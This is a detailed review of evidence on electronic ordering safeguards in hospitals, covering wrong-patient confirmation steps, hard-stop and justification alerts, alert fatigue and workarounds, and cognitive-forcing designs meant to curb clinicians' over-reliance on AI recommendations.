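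*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a step that needed no typing but took longer than a click. In five New York emergency departments, a box appeared at the start of every ordering session. According to The Hospitalist, it showed the patient's full name, birth date and record number. Clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity and continue.

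NEJM Clinician reports that wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% below its original level, so clinicians had not simply learned to ignore the confirmation box.

Green and colleagues compared the emergency departments before and after the change, without randomisation, and used inpatient orders over the same period as a second comparison. The reduction remained when compared with the inpatient orders, which makes a hospital-wide cause less likely. Something else that changed only in the emergency departments could still account for part of it.

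On average, clinicians kept the box open for 4.2 seconds, well beyond the forced wait. The average was 4.9 seconds when they then reported having the wrong patient and 4.1 seconds otherwise. Robert Wears titled his editorial in the same issue "'Just a Few Seconds of Your Time…' at Least 130 Million Times a Year". Because the box appeared so often, each prevented event took 1.5 hours of physician time. The delay was about 2.1 minutes per shift, so a physician would work roughly 43 shifts for each event prevented.

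However, 1.5 hours is the time needed to prevent a near miss, which the clinician would have corrected anyway. The time needed to prevent an error that reaches a patient depends on how many wrong-patient orders go unnoticed, which nobody knows.

### Re-typing in a Bronx hospital

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* describes the Bronx project, which also used re-typing, in the emergency department of St. Barnabas Hospital. Clinicians typed the patient's initials and year of birth at the start of each session. If these didn't match the open chart, they got a second try in case they had made a typing error. After a second mismatch, the software blocked the order.

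Retract-and-reorder events in the department fell 35%, from an average of 6.125 a week to 4. The step added 6.2 seconds per session at first, and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system better.

The 35% reduction is similar to the randomised trial's result but much less reliable. The project had no control group and measured the effect for only eight weeks, which at 4 events a week is 32 events. If the earlier average also covered eight weeks, it was based on 49 events, and the difference between 49 and 32 could be due to chance.

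The emergency department's share of all such events in the health system also fell, from 37% to 19%. A 35% drop in the department would have lowered its share only to about 28% if the number elsewhere had stayed the same. Events elsewhere must have risen considerably, so the counts were probably changing for reasons unrelated to the new step.

Anecdotally, staff told the project team that the prompt made them realise they had the wrong patient before they had typed anything. According to the same report, clinicians in the study by Green and colleagues, who had no typing to do, backed out of about one session in 200 because they had selected the wrong patient.

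### Fewer open charts and patient photographs

Two other changes aimed at the same error without asking clinicians to confirm anything.

Limiting how many charts a clinician can have open at once is meant to reduce errors that come from switching between patients. In 2016, US safety guidance recommended a limit of one chart. *Limiting the number of open charts does not impact wrong patient order* (2020) found that wrong-patient orders did not fall significantly when 13 emergency departments cut the limit from four charts to two.

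*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a randomised trial and several other studies also found no benefit from limiting how many charts a clinician can have open, so the revised guidance no longer recommends it. The limit probably failed partly because a doctor with a single chart open can still have the wrong one open. It also led some clinicians to get around it by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally.

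The other change was to show a photograph of the patient at the top of the record. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied more than 2.5 million orders in a Boston emergency department. There were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 without one. The rate was about 28% lower with a photograph, and the odds were 43% lower after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups (odds ratio 0.57, interval 0.52 to 0.61).

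The hospital did not choose at random which patients to photograph. Very sick patients were less likely to have a photograph, and clinicians made fewer wrong-patient orders for them, which explains why the adjustment increased the apparent benefit. Differences the researchers didn't record could have biased the result in either direction. In another non-randomised study, *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of these events among children in hospital.

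So photographs may work about as well as re-typing, although the evidence for them is weaker. Registration staff have to take the pictures, but the clinician placing an order loses no time. The revised US guidance rates photographs "strong", a rating reserved for practices that studies have linked to improvement. An earlier version recommended typing the patient's initials before signing an order, according to Columbia University, but re-typing does not appear in the summary of the new recommendations by Weatherford and colleagues.

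### What an extra login proves

An extra login also takes effort, but it checks the clinician's identity, not the patient's. For example, the US Drug Enforcement Administration requires doctors to use two-factor authentication when they electronically sign a prescription for a controlled drug such as morphine. They have to prove who they are in two ways, such as with a password and a code from a device they carry.

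This makes it much harder for someone with a stolen password to issue prescriptions, and harder for a doctor to deny having signed one. Both are good reasons for the step. But a doctor who is about to prescribe ten times the intended dose will pass both checks, because they only confirm the doctor's identity.

If the signing screen also displays the patient's name and the dose, the doctor may notice a mistake there. That benefit comes from the display, which a hospital could show without asking for a second login.

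No published study seems to have measured whether clinicians catch more or fewer errors after a hospital adds a login or adopts single sign-on, which lets staff sign in once for several programs. Research on logins tends to deal with security and convenience. *Enhancing Privacy Controls for Patients via a Selective Authentic Electronic Health Record* reports interviews with medical staff about a two-factor system for logging in and signing documents. Some worried about the time it took, the number of clicks and having to use a mobile phone.

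An extra login could prevent some errors and cause others. Green and Adelman list failing to log off among the likely causes of wrong-patient errors, since the next person at the computer may order in whatever chart is open. A fresh login would prevent that. But when staff at the Bronx hospital reviewed why wrong-patient orders happened, they repeatedly cited multiple logins as a contributing factor, along with interruptions. This was their judgement, not a measurement, but it makes sense, because having to find a phone and type in a code while keeping an order in mind is itself an interruption.

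If extra logins are annoying enough, staff may also share credentials, as some did when hospitals limited open charts. The record will then name the wrong person, even though identifying the user is the one thing these logins do well. A hospital may still need a second login for security or to comply with the law, but it has no evidence that the login works as a check on the content of an order.

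### Why re-typing might work

One explanation for these results is that a step helps when it makes clinicians work with the information that would reveal the error, such as the patient's identity in a wrong-patient order.

| Change | Does it draw attention to who the patient is? | Type of evidence | Retract-and-reorder events |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click to confirm identity | Yes | Randomised (Adelman and colleagues) | 16% lower odds |
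| 2.5-second wait, then confirm | Yes | Before and after, with inpatient comparison (Green and colleagues) | 30% lower rate |
| Re-typing initials, sex and age | Yes | Randomised (Adelman and colleagues) | 40% lower odds |
| Photograph in the record | Yes | Not randomised (Salmasian and colleagues) | 43% lower odds |
| Fewer open charts | No | Randomised and before-and-after (Weatherford and colleagues) | No significant change |
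| Extra login | No | None | Unknown |

The results fit the explanation fairly well, since every change that drew attention to the patient's identity was associated with fewer events, and the one tested change that didn't draw attention to it made no difference. But the percentages come from different hospitals and study designs, so they can only be used to rank the two steps that Adelman and colleagues compared directly.

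It may be enough for clinicians to take in the right information at the right moment, without handling it. They don't handle a photograph, and the Bronx staff noticed their mistakes before typing. Typing would then help by making people look at something they would otherwise click past.

Re-typing the initials can also catch an error directly. If the clinician types the initials of the patient they have in mind, the software can stop them when those initials don't match the open chart. This check fails if the clinician copies the initials from the top of the screen, so a hospital that wants it might hide the patient's details while the clinician types. Neither the trial by Adelman and colleagues nor the Bronx project compared re-typing with the details hidden and with them visible.

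Re-typing patient details may instead work just because it takes longer. The forced delay involved no typing and was still followed by a 30% drop in errors. To settle this, a trial would need another group that spends the same few seconds typing something irrelevant, such as today's date. If that group made just as few errors, the pause would explain the effect. Until someone runs such a trial, the better guess is that clinicians need to engage with the right information.

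### From slips to wrong advice

All of these studies concern slips, in which a clinician has the right plan but carries it out incorrectly. Adelman (2022), in *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations*, calls these execution errors and distinguishes them from planning errors, in which the intended action is wrong. Ordering a drug in the wrong patient's chart is an execution error, while accepting an AI's wrong diagnosis and treating the patient for it is a planning error.

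A doctor in the wrong chart already knows which patient the antibiotic is for, and only has to notice that the name on the screen is different. But a doctor with the wrong diagnosis has no correct answer in mind to compare it with, so re-typing it would only confirm that they had entered what they meant to.

The software can reject the wrong initials because the chart contains the right ones, but it has no such record of the correct diagnosis. In this case, the software also produced the mistake.

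False rejections are also less of a problem with re-typing, though they are a risk with any step that makes physicians doubt AI advice. A clinician who is in the right chart and types the right initials can continue. During testing in the Bronx, however, a software fault locked some clinicians out of ordering for a patient for the whole visit, until technicians fixed it.

For these reasons, the 40% reduction is not a reliable estimate of how many AI errors re-typing would catch. The figures for added time apply more readily to AI orders, since typing a few details takes about as long whether a doctor or an AI suggested the order.

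The results apply best to AI errors that resemble slips. Suppose an AI tool drafts an order in the wrong patient's chart, or adds a zero to a dose the doctor dictated. The doctor knows the right patient and the right dose, so having to enter them again could expose the mistake. The size of the benefit is still uncertain, because doctors might check a drafted order less carefully than one they wrote themselves.

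To help doctors catch advice that is wrong in substance, a confirmation step would have to bring up the facts that contradict it. For example, the software might recommend the full dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Re-typing the dose would only copy the error, but typing in the patient's latest kidney test result would at least make the doctor look at the evidence that the dose is too high.

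This is an extrapolation from the wrong-patient studies and would need its own trial. It also requires designers to know in advance which fact would expose the error. That is feasible for drug doses, where the relevant facts are often known, but much harder for a diagnosis, where the decisive fact could be anywhere in the record or something nobody has asked the patient about yet.

Researchers would also need a different way to count errors. A physician who believes a wrong diagnosis has no reason to cancel the order ten minutes later, so no retract-and-reorder event occurs. Newer versions of the measure count orders that a clinician cancels and places again for the same patient with a change, such as a different dose. Adelman reports that interviews confirmed 76.7% of the wrong-dose events as errors, under a definition that included planning errors, such as those caused by a lack of knowledge.

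A hospital could use this version to see how often clinicians quickly correct doses that an AI suggested. It would miss any error that the same clinician did not correct within 30 minutes, including errors that a pharmacist cancelled. In one study that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the medication ordering errors. If the number of corrections fell after the hospital added a confirmation step, clinicians might be accepting fewer wrong doses or noticing fewer of them afterwards.

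## Alerts that block an order or demand a reason

Clinicians go through identity checks at the start of every ordering session. Alerts appear only when an order breaks a rule that doctors or pharmacists have built into the ordering software, such as a rule against combining two drugs that are dangerous together or giving too high a dose to a patient with failing kidneys. Some alerts make it harder than others to continue with the order.

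### What the clinician can do at each alert

| Type of alert | What the software does | How the clinician can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Passive alert | Shows a message without interrupting | Ignore it |
| Soft stop | Interrupts with a warning | Dismiss it, usually with one click |
| Required reason | Holds the order until a field contains something | Select or type a reason |
| Hard stop | Refuses the order | Meet a set condition or get someone else's approval, if the hospital allows either |

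Researchers disagree about what counts as a hard stop. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, use the term only when the clinician can't proceed at all or needs a third party to override the alert. They call an alert a soft stop if the clinician can pass it by entering a reason. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any alert that requires a response.

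When a hospital reads that hard stops work, it matters whether the alert required a reason or an override from someone else. Clinicians can enter a reason on their own, but an outside override involves a second person, often a pharmacist, who may know more about the drug.

### The warfarin trial

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but it is more likely to cause bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept doing so. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial in which they and their colleagues tried blocking the order instead.

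The trial involved nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals, most of them doctors in training. Half continued to get phone calls. When clinicians in the other half ordered the second drug, a pop-up told them that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Because of these exceptions, the researchers called the alert a "nearly" hard stop.

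Strom and Schinnar counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), and in the control group on 20 of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared (13.5%). They describe clinicians with the alert as 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is the reduction in the odds (adjusted odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). The actual rate of reordering was about half that of the control group (42.8% compared with 86.5%). The ten-minute limit may also have understated the effect of the phone calls, since it excluded changes clinicians made after a later call.

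Each month the researchers checked for treatment that the alert had delayed or prevented, and they found four affected patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two received warfarin late, by one day and three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after six months. Before the trial began, the same board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from the control group.

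The alerts in this group concerned only 52 patients, so the four who had a delay were roughly one in 13. The trial's main measure did not capture these delays, because it counted giving up on a drug as the "desired" response even when the patient needed that drug. It is unknown whether the alert did more good than harm. The researchers would have had to review the records of patients who took both drugs to find out how many bleeds it might have prevented.

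The rule behind this alert was sound for most patients, but the alert made the right treatment harder to give to the few for whom the rule was wrong. The same could happen with AI advice. If clinicians need permission to depart from a recommendation, a hard stop will push them towards commission errors whenever the recommendation is wrong.

### What the reviews add

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Most reported improvements in care, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, but only four compared a hard stop directly with a soft stop. The hard stop worked better in three of them. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining a patient, the two worked about equally well. None of the four compared how often patients came to harm. The evidence for choosing a hard stop over a soft one is therefore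 limited, especially when harm is the main concern.

A newer review by Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, covers prescribing alerts more generally. It found a benefit for prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, but the benefit was less common in randomised trials (eight of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56). One would expect this gap if some of the improvements in the weaker, non-randomised studies would have happened without alerts. For instance, only 12 of those 56 studies allowed for seasonal differences.

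Bell and colleagues sort alerts only into interruptive and passive ones, so their figures can't show whether alerts that are harder to override work better. They also count the warfarin trial among the eight successful randomised trials, because the alert did change prescribing. Few of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients.

### A written reason that colleagues can read

Instead of blocking an order, an alert can require the clinician to give a reason for it. *Effect of behavioral interventions on inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among primary care practices* (Meeker, Linder and Fox, 2016) reports a randomised trial of this approach in 47 practices. The trial targeted antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help, such as colds.

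*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how the prompt worked in the pilot study. When a doctor prescribed an antibiotic for one of these diagnoses, the software summarised the guideline and asked for a justification in the doctor's own words, which other clinicians could read in the patient's record. If the doctor left the field empty, the record stated that no justification was given. A doctor who cancelled the antibiotic didn't have to write anything.

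In the main trial, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits with the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% without it, MDedge reports. The prompt's effect was therefore about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), according to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. Without a control group, the prompt would have appeared to cause the full 18-point fall. Every clinician had received training on the guidelines beforehand, which may explain some of the fall in the control group.

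The smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect from the prompt. Overall prescribing for these diagnoses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% during the pilot, which left little room for any one prompt to make a difference. The result was also too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

It isn't clear that writing a reason made doctors think harder about the patient. The main trial also tested monthly emails that told doctors whether their prescribing rate was among the lowest in their region. These emails didn't ask for reasons, but inappropriate prescribing fell by 16.3 percentage points in that group, nearly as much as the 18.1 points with the written reason. Some practices may have received both measures, because the researchers assigned each one separately. Still, the similar declines suggest that doctors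 were responding at least partly to what colleagues would think of them.

Inappropriate prescribing rose again after the measures stopped, according to ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017).

Much of this evidence may not carry over to AI errors. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a cold has probably heard that it won't help, so having to defend the decision in public can change it. But when a doctor believes an AI's wrong diagnosis, they have nothing to be embarrassed about and can sincerely justify it in writing.

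The prompt also required a reason only for prescribing, which was appropriate because the guideline had already established which choice was better. But nobody knows in advance whether a particular AI recommendation is right. If clinicians have to give a reason for rejecting AI advice, they will probably reject less of it, including less of the wrong advice. If they have to give a reason for accepting it, they should reject more of both the wrong advice and the correct advice.

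### Asking what the drug is for

An indication alert appears when a doctor orders a drug and the patient's list of medical problems doesn't include a condition it treats. If the order is for a diabetes drug and the list doesn't mention diabetes, for example, either the list is incomplete or something is wrong with the order. The software prompts the doctor to add the problem that the drug is meant to treat.

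*Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) reports a study of these alerts at two US health systems. Each chose drugs with only a few well-defined uses. The New York system added a required field to the order form, while the Chicago-area system showed doctors a pop-up. The researchers compared the 33 weeks before the alerts with the 65 weeks after, without a control group.

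With the alerts, doctors added about 65,000 problems to patients' problem lists per 100,000 orders, up from about 20,000. A chart review found that roughly nine in ten of the added problems were accurate.

The researchers looked for errors by counting abandon-and-reorder events. In the wrong-patient version, a clinician starts to order a drug, leaves the order unsigned, and orders the same drug for a different patient within ten minutes. These events rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. In the wrong-drug version, the clinician switches to a drug with a similar name for the same patient. Those events rose from 280 to 373.

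These events record errors that clinicians noticed before signing. If doctors opened the wrong chart as often as before, a rise in abandoned orders could mean that the alert helped them notice the mistake more often. A doctor who has to explain why this patient needs a diabetes drug may realise that the wrong patient's chart is open. Lambert favours this explanation.

If the explanation is correct, fewer wrong-patient orders should have reached signing, and retract-and-reorder events should have fallen. They didn't, but this isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because the researchers calculated the retract-and-reorder rate from all completed orders for the study drugs, and only about 13% of those triggered an alert. If retractions were equally common with and without alerts, halving them among orders with alerts would have lowered the overall rate by only about 6%, or less than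 one event per 100,000 orders, which is far too small for the study to detect.

There are less encouraging explanations for the rise:

- Clinicians may have abandoned orders because the alert was a nuisance. A doctor could leave an order unfinished to avoid the extra field, move on to the next patient and prescribe the same common drug there. Lambert reports that only about 25% of wrong-patient abandon-and-reorder events are confirmed errors, a far smaller share than for retract-and-reorder events.
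- Clinicians may have started more orders in the wrong chart. The study overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which badly disrupted care in New York. But more wrong-chart orders should also have produced more retractions, and the retraction rate stayed flat.
- Part of the rise could be chance or an existing trend. Lambert's regression, which allows for trends, puts the immediate jump at 78 events per 100,000 orders. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 2 to 154.

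There were 120 extra events per 100,000 alerts. If all of them were real errors, it would take about 830 alerts to intercept one error; if only a quarter were, it would take about 3,300. The second estimate holds only if the share of real errors stayed at a quarter after the alerts began. Researchers could check this share by contacting clinicians shortly after each event, as Adelman and colleagues did for retractions.

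Asking what a drug is for makes the doctor consider whether the order fits the patient, which re-typing the patient's details does not. It could also expose an AI-drafted order for a drug whose name resembles the intended one, but a doctor who had accepted a wrong AI diagnosis would enter that diagnosis as the reason for the drug.

### Why clinicians stop reading alerts

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a prompt that people see repeatedly, and hospital alerts are frequent enough that it can develop. *Factors Associated With Medication Warning Acceptance for Hospitalized Adults* (Knight, Falade and colleagues, 2015) examined 40,391 warnings at a Baltimore hospital. All were soft stops, which clinicians could override with one click, and clinicians withdrew the order only 4% of the time.

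They withdrew it least often for the drugs that produced the most warnings (1.9%) and most often for those with the fewest (7.0%), which is consistent with habituation. They also heeded warnings less often for drugs on a national list of especially dangerous medicines (2.4%) than for other drugs (4.5%).

But the warnings may also have deserved different responses. Knight and colleagues suspect that especially dangerous drugs had more low-quality warnings, and they didn't check whether each warning was valid. Nearly half of the warnings concerned duplicate orders. The software produced a duplicate warning whenever the patient had received the same drug by any route within the past day, so a doctor who switched a patient from an injection to tablets would see one. Overriding that warning is often correct. An override rate therefore doesn't measure missed errors, and a hospital can't tell from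 a 96% rate whether its clinicians are careless or its alerts are poor.

Making overrides more laborious doesn't necessarily make them rare. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors who wanted to override a serious interaction alert had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed every day. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a year of these alerts. After combining repeated alerts for the same patient, doctor and drugs, they had 170. Doctors overrode 111 of them (65.3%), which is within the range of 49% to 96% that an earlier review had found for interaction alerts in general.

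These doctors almost certainly saw the warning, so habituation is a poor explanation for their overrides. They may have judged that the patient needed both drugs. The most common combination was a statin with a fibrate, which both lower blood fats. The researchers found no recorded harm from any of the overridden combinations, although zero cases in 111 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%. The hospital's rule may have been too broad and wasted doctors' and pharmacists' time.

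The best way to detect habituation is to follow one alert over time. In the warfarin trial, the share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though it stayed above the control group's throughout. Habituation may have caused the decline, or clinicians who had no good reason to combine the drugs may have soon stopped trying, so that later alerts increasingly reached those who did have one.

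Frequent prompts don't always lose their effect. The forced delay that Green and colleagues tested kept most of its apparent benefit for two years, perhaps because its message concerned the one thing the clinician needed to check.

Recent work still treats habituation as a problem. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes clinicians who respond less to both critical and minor warnings as alerts multiply. One remedy is to remove alerts where they matter least. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that Sanford Health, a US health system, did this with alerts about painkillers that don't suit a patient's genes. In April 2023 it turned the alerts off in surgical areas, where orders for these drugs are active only briefly.

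### How clinicians get around a step

Clinicians who can't dismiss a step may complete it without doing what its designers intended. Three of the ten studies in the Powers review that examined users' experience found that hard stops were unpopular. TechTarget describes some of the workarounds. At one hospital, doctors avoided a note template because they were supposed to record the purpose of chemotherapy in it. At another, researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold for an alert. Doctors completed a compulsory pain assessment in the fastest way they could, even when this produced contradictory records.

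Requiring a reason encourages the same behaviour. Doctors in Hokkaido had to click a button giving their reason for each override, and nearly all of them chose "others". The researchers thought this might indicate negligence and couldn't analyse the reasons. A free-text field removes that option, but a clinician can still type a full stop or paste the sentence they used last time. Software can check that the field isn't empty much more easily than it can check that the reason makes sense.

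These workarounds can do more damage than an ignored pop-up. A false value stays in the patient's record, where another doctor or an AI system may later rely on it.

But clinicians don't always choose the quickest way past an alert. In the warfarin trial, claiming that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia was quicker than phoning a pharmacist, but clinicians used that exception for only seven of the 194 alerts. They may be less willing to enter a specific false statement about a patient than to choose "others". If so, designers who must ask for a reason would do better to list specific clinical reasons and leave out "others", although clinicians would then need another way to place orders for patients with unusual needs.

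### A confirmation on every AI recommendation

The alerts in these studies appeared only when an order met some criterion for concern, whereas a confirmation attached to every AI recommendation would appear regardless. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, 99 of every 100 confirmations would be for sound advice, and clinicians would learn that confirming is nearly always right. A click would probably become automatic, much like the response to the most frequent warnings in Baltimore.

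A hard stop on every AI suggestion would be impractical as well as risky. Hokkaido University Hospital issued about 37,500 prescriptions a month. If an AI suggested a tenth of them and each needed a pharmacist's approval, the pharmacy would receive about 125 requests a day. Patients would wait for treatment that was almost always correct. In the warfarin trial, a rule covering a single pair of drugs caused four treatment delays in six months.

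Requiring a reason every time would take less staff time, but it would encourage clinicians to reuse the same sentence. The antibiotic prompt partly avoided this problem because it appeared only for certain diagnoses and doctors could bypass it by following the guideline. If clinicians had to give a reason for both accepting and rejecting AI advice, they could not avoid writing one, and every case would produce more text.

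A hospital that still wants a universal confirmation step, perhaps to record who accepted each recommendation, should test whether it catches errors after clinicians have used it for several months, because results from the first few weeks are likely to be too favourable. The test would need deliberately planted errors, since a log of completed confirmations would look the same whether or not clinicians had checked the advice.

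## Prompts, waits and written reasons attached to AI advice

Unlike most ordering alerts, AI advice is usually not based on an agreed rule, so the clinician has to judge whether it fits the patient. Some designers try to prompt that judgement with cognitive forcing, a step that makes the user think through the case before accepting the advice. The step might be a question, a wait or a box for written reasons.

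### Where cognitive forcing comes from

Cognitive forcing is based on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). Fast thinking uses rules of thumb and is usually good enough, as when an experienced doctor recognises shingles at a glance. But it leads to predictable mistakes. Because slow thinking takes effort, people rarely switch to it unprompted.

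Before anyone applied the idea to AI advice, doctors tried to force that switch with checklists, diagnostic time-outs (pauses to reconsider the diagnosis) and instructions to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) contrasts these measures, which act during the decision, with courses on bias, which have to change how clinicians think weeks or months later. The paper cites earlier research in which forcing improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

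They also suggest that automation bias arises because people form a general impression of how good an AI system is and follow or ignore its advice accordingly, rarely weighing each recommendation separately. Explaining the advice may not help, because people can take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without reading it. If this is right, a step that makes people think about the particular case should help them notice when the advice is wrong.

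### The experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing to AI advice, testing it on 199 people from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Later studies still compare their results with this experiment, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the participants weren't clinicians and the researchers simulated the AI.

For each photograph of a meal, participants had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the high-carbohydrate ingredient and suggested replacing something already low in carbohydrate.

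There were six conditions:

- With no AI, participants saw only the photograph and the lists.
- With an explanation, they immediately saw the AI's suggested replacements and how each would affect carbohydrate and flavour.
- With uncertainty, they saw the same information, plus the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure.
- On demand, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- With updating, they chose for themselves, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
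- With a wait, they saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice.

The researchers grouped the button, the updating and the wait together as cognitive forcing, and compared that group with the two conditions that showed advice immediately. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| What participants chose | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing steps |
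|---|---|---|---|
| The right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 27% | 26% |

Forcing steps substantially cut acceptance of the wrong suggestion, from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Wrong advice lowered the share of right answers by 41 percentage points compared with no AI, and the forcing steps recovered only 19 of those points.

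The effect was also weaker when participants had to get both ingredients right. By that standard, they followed the AI's wrong suggestion 30% of the time without forcing and 26% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The share of fully correct answers did rise significantly, from 3% to 9%.

Across all the questions, participants identified the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse when it was right. A rough estimate from the averages is that accuracy on correct advice fell from about 72% to 67%. The fall could be due to chance, but it's what one would expect if forcing also led participants to reject some correct advice.

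If those rates stayed the same, forcing would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, people would make about four more mistakes per 100 decisions with forcing than without it. These figures are not a sound basis for predicting how a hospital's own clinicians would perform.

The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so waiting 30 seconds may have worked as well as choosing first. But small differences would have been hard to detect because each participant saw only three wrong suggestions in each condition.

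### Unpopular steps and the need for cognition

Participants rated the forcing interfaces as more complex than the ones that showed advice immediately (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Their ratings of trust, preference and difficulty did not differ significantly. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it.

Their evidence for the trade-off is a correlation. Participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. But someone who notices a system's mistakes has good reason to trust it less, so the low ratings may partly result from catching errors rather than from disliking the extra step. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the steps, but also quotes the view that professionals in fields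 such as healthcare may be more willing than consumers to tolerate them.

The researchers also gave participants a four-item questionnaire on need for cognition, a trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of participants who identified the right ingredient to remove by similar amounts in both halves, from 8% to 29% in the higher-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the lower-scoring half.

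The halves differed more on the full task. Forcing raised the share of people who got both ingredients right from 2% to 11% among high scorers but only from 3% to 6% among low scorers, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think. This may be true, but they tested each half separately, and a significant effect in only one half doesn't show that the two effects differ.

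Without forcing, high scorers followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers, who more often chose some other wrong ingredient. A hospital therefore can't assume that clinicians who enjoy hard problems will check the AI without being asked.

### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* noted that nobody had explored how forcing steps might affect decisions in psychiatric care. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) have since done so in *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*, published in Scientific Reports. They tested three forcing steps with 373 participants who received biased AI recommendations while making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the steps reduced the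 effect of that bias on decisions, and that they failed particularly among participants with a low need for cognition.

In an earlier experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

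Bias is hard to catch one case at a time. A recommendation to call the police may look reasonable for one patient, and the bias becomes obvious only when the same system recommends medical help for a similar patient from another group. Asking someone to reconsider a single case may therefore not reveal it.

But the unaided participants in the earlier experiment made unbiased decisions, so people could do this kind of task well using their own judgement. A forcing step that made them use it should have helped. If the participants in the study by Vejandla and colleagues were equally capable, lack of ability doesn't explain why the steps failed.

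### A pop-up for ten general practitioners

*Unseen but Influential* (Hallaert, Albrecq and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a milder step with practising doctors. At the University of Namur in Belgium, ten general practitioners each worked through two written cases in a mock patient record. They entered the details, clicked a button and received a diagnosis that seemed to be produced on the spot, though the researchers had generated it earlier with GPT-4.

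For one of the two cases, a pop-up reminded the doctor of their responsibility, and the software then asked whether they agreed with the diagnosis. For the other case, the diagnosis appeared without these steps. The researchers randomised the order and which case had the pop-up. Doctors could edit the diagnosis in both versions.

Seven of the ten doctors changed the diagnosis when they had the pop-up, and three changed it when they did not. Those three changed it in both versions, so four doctors changed it only with the pop-up.

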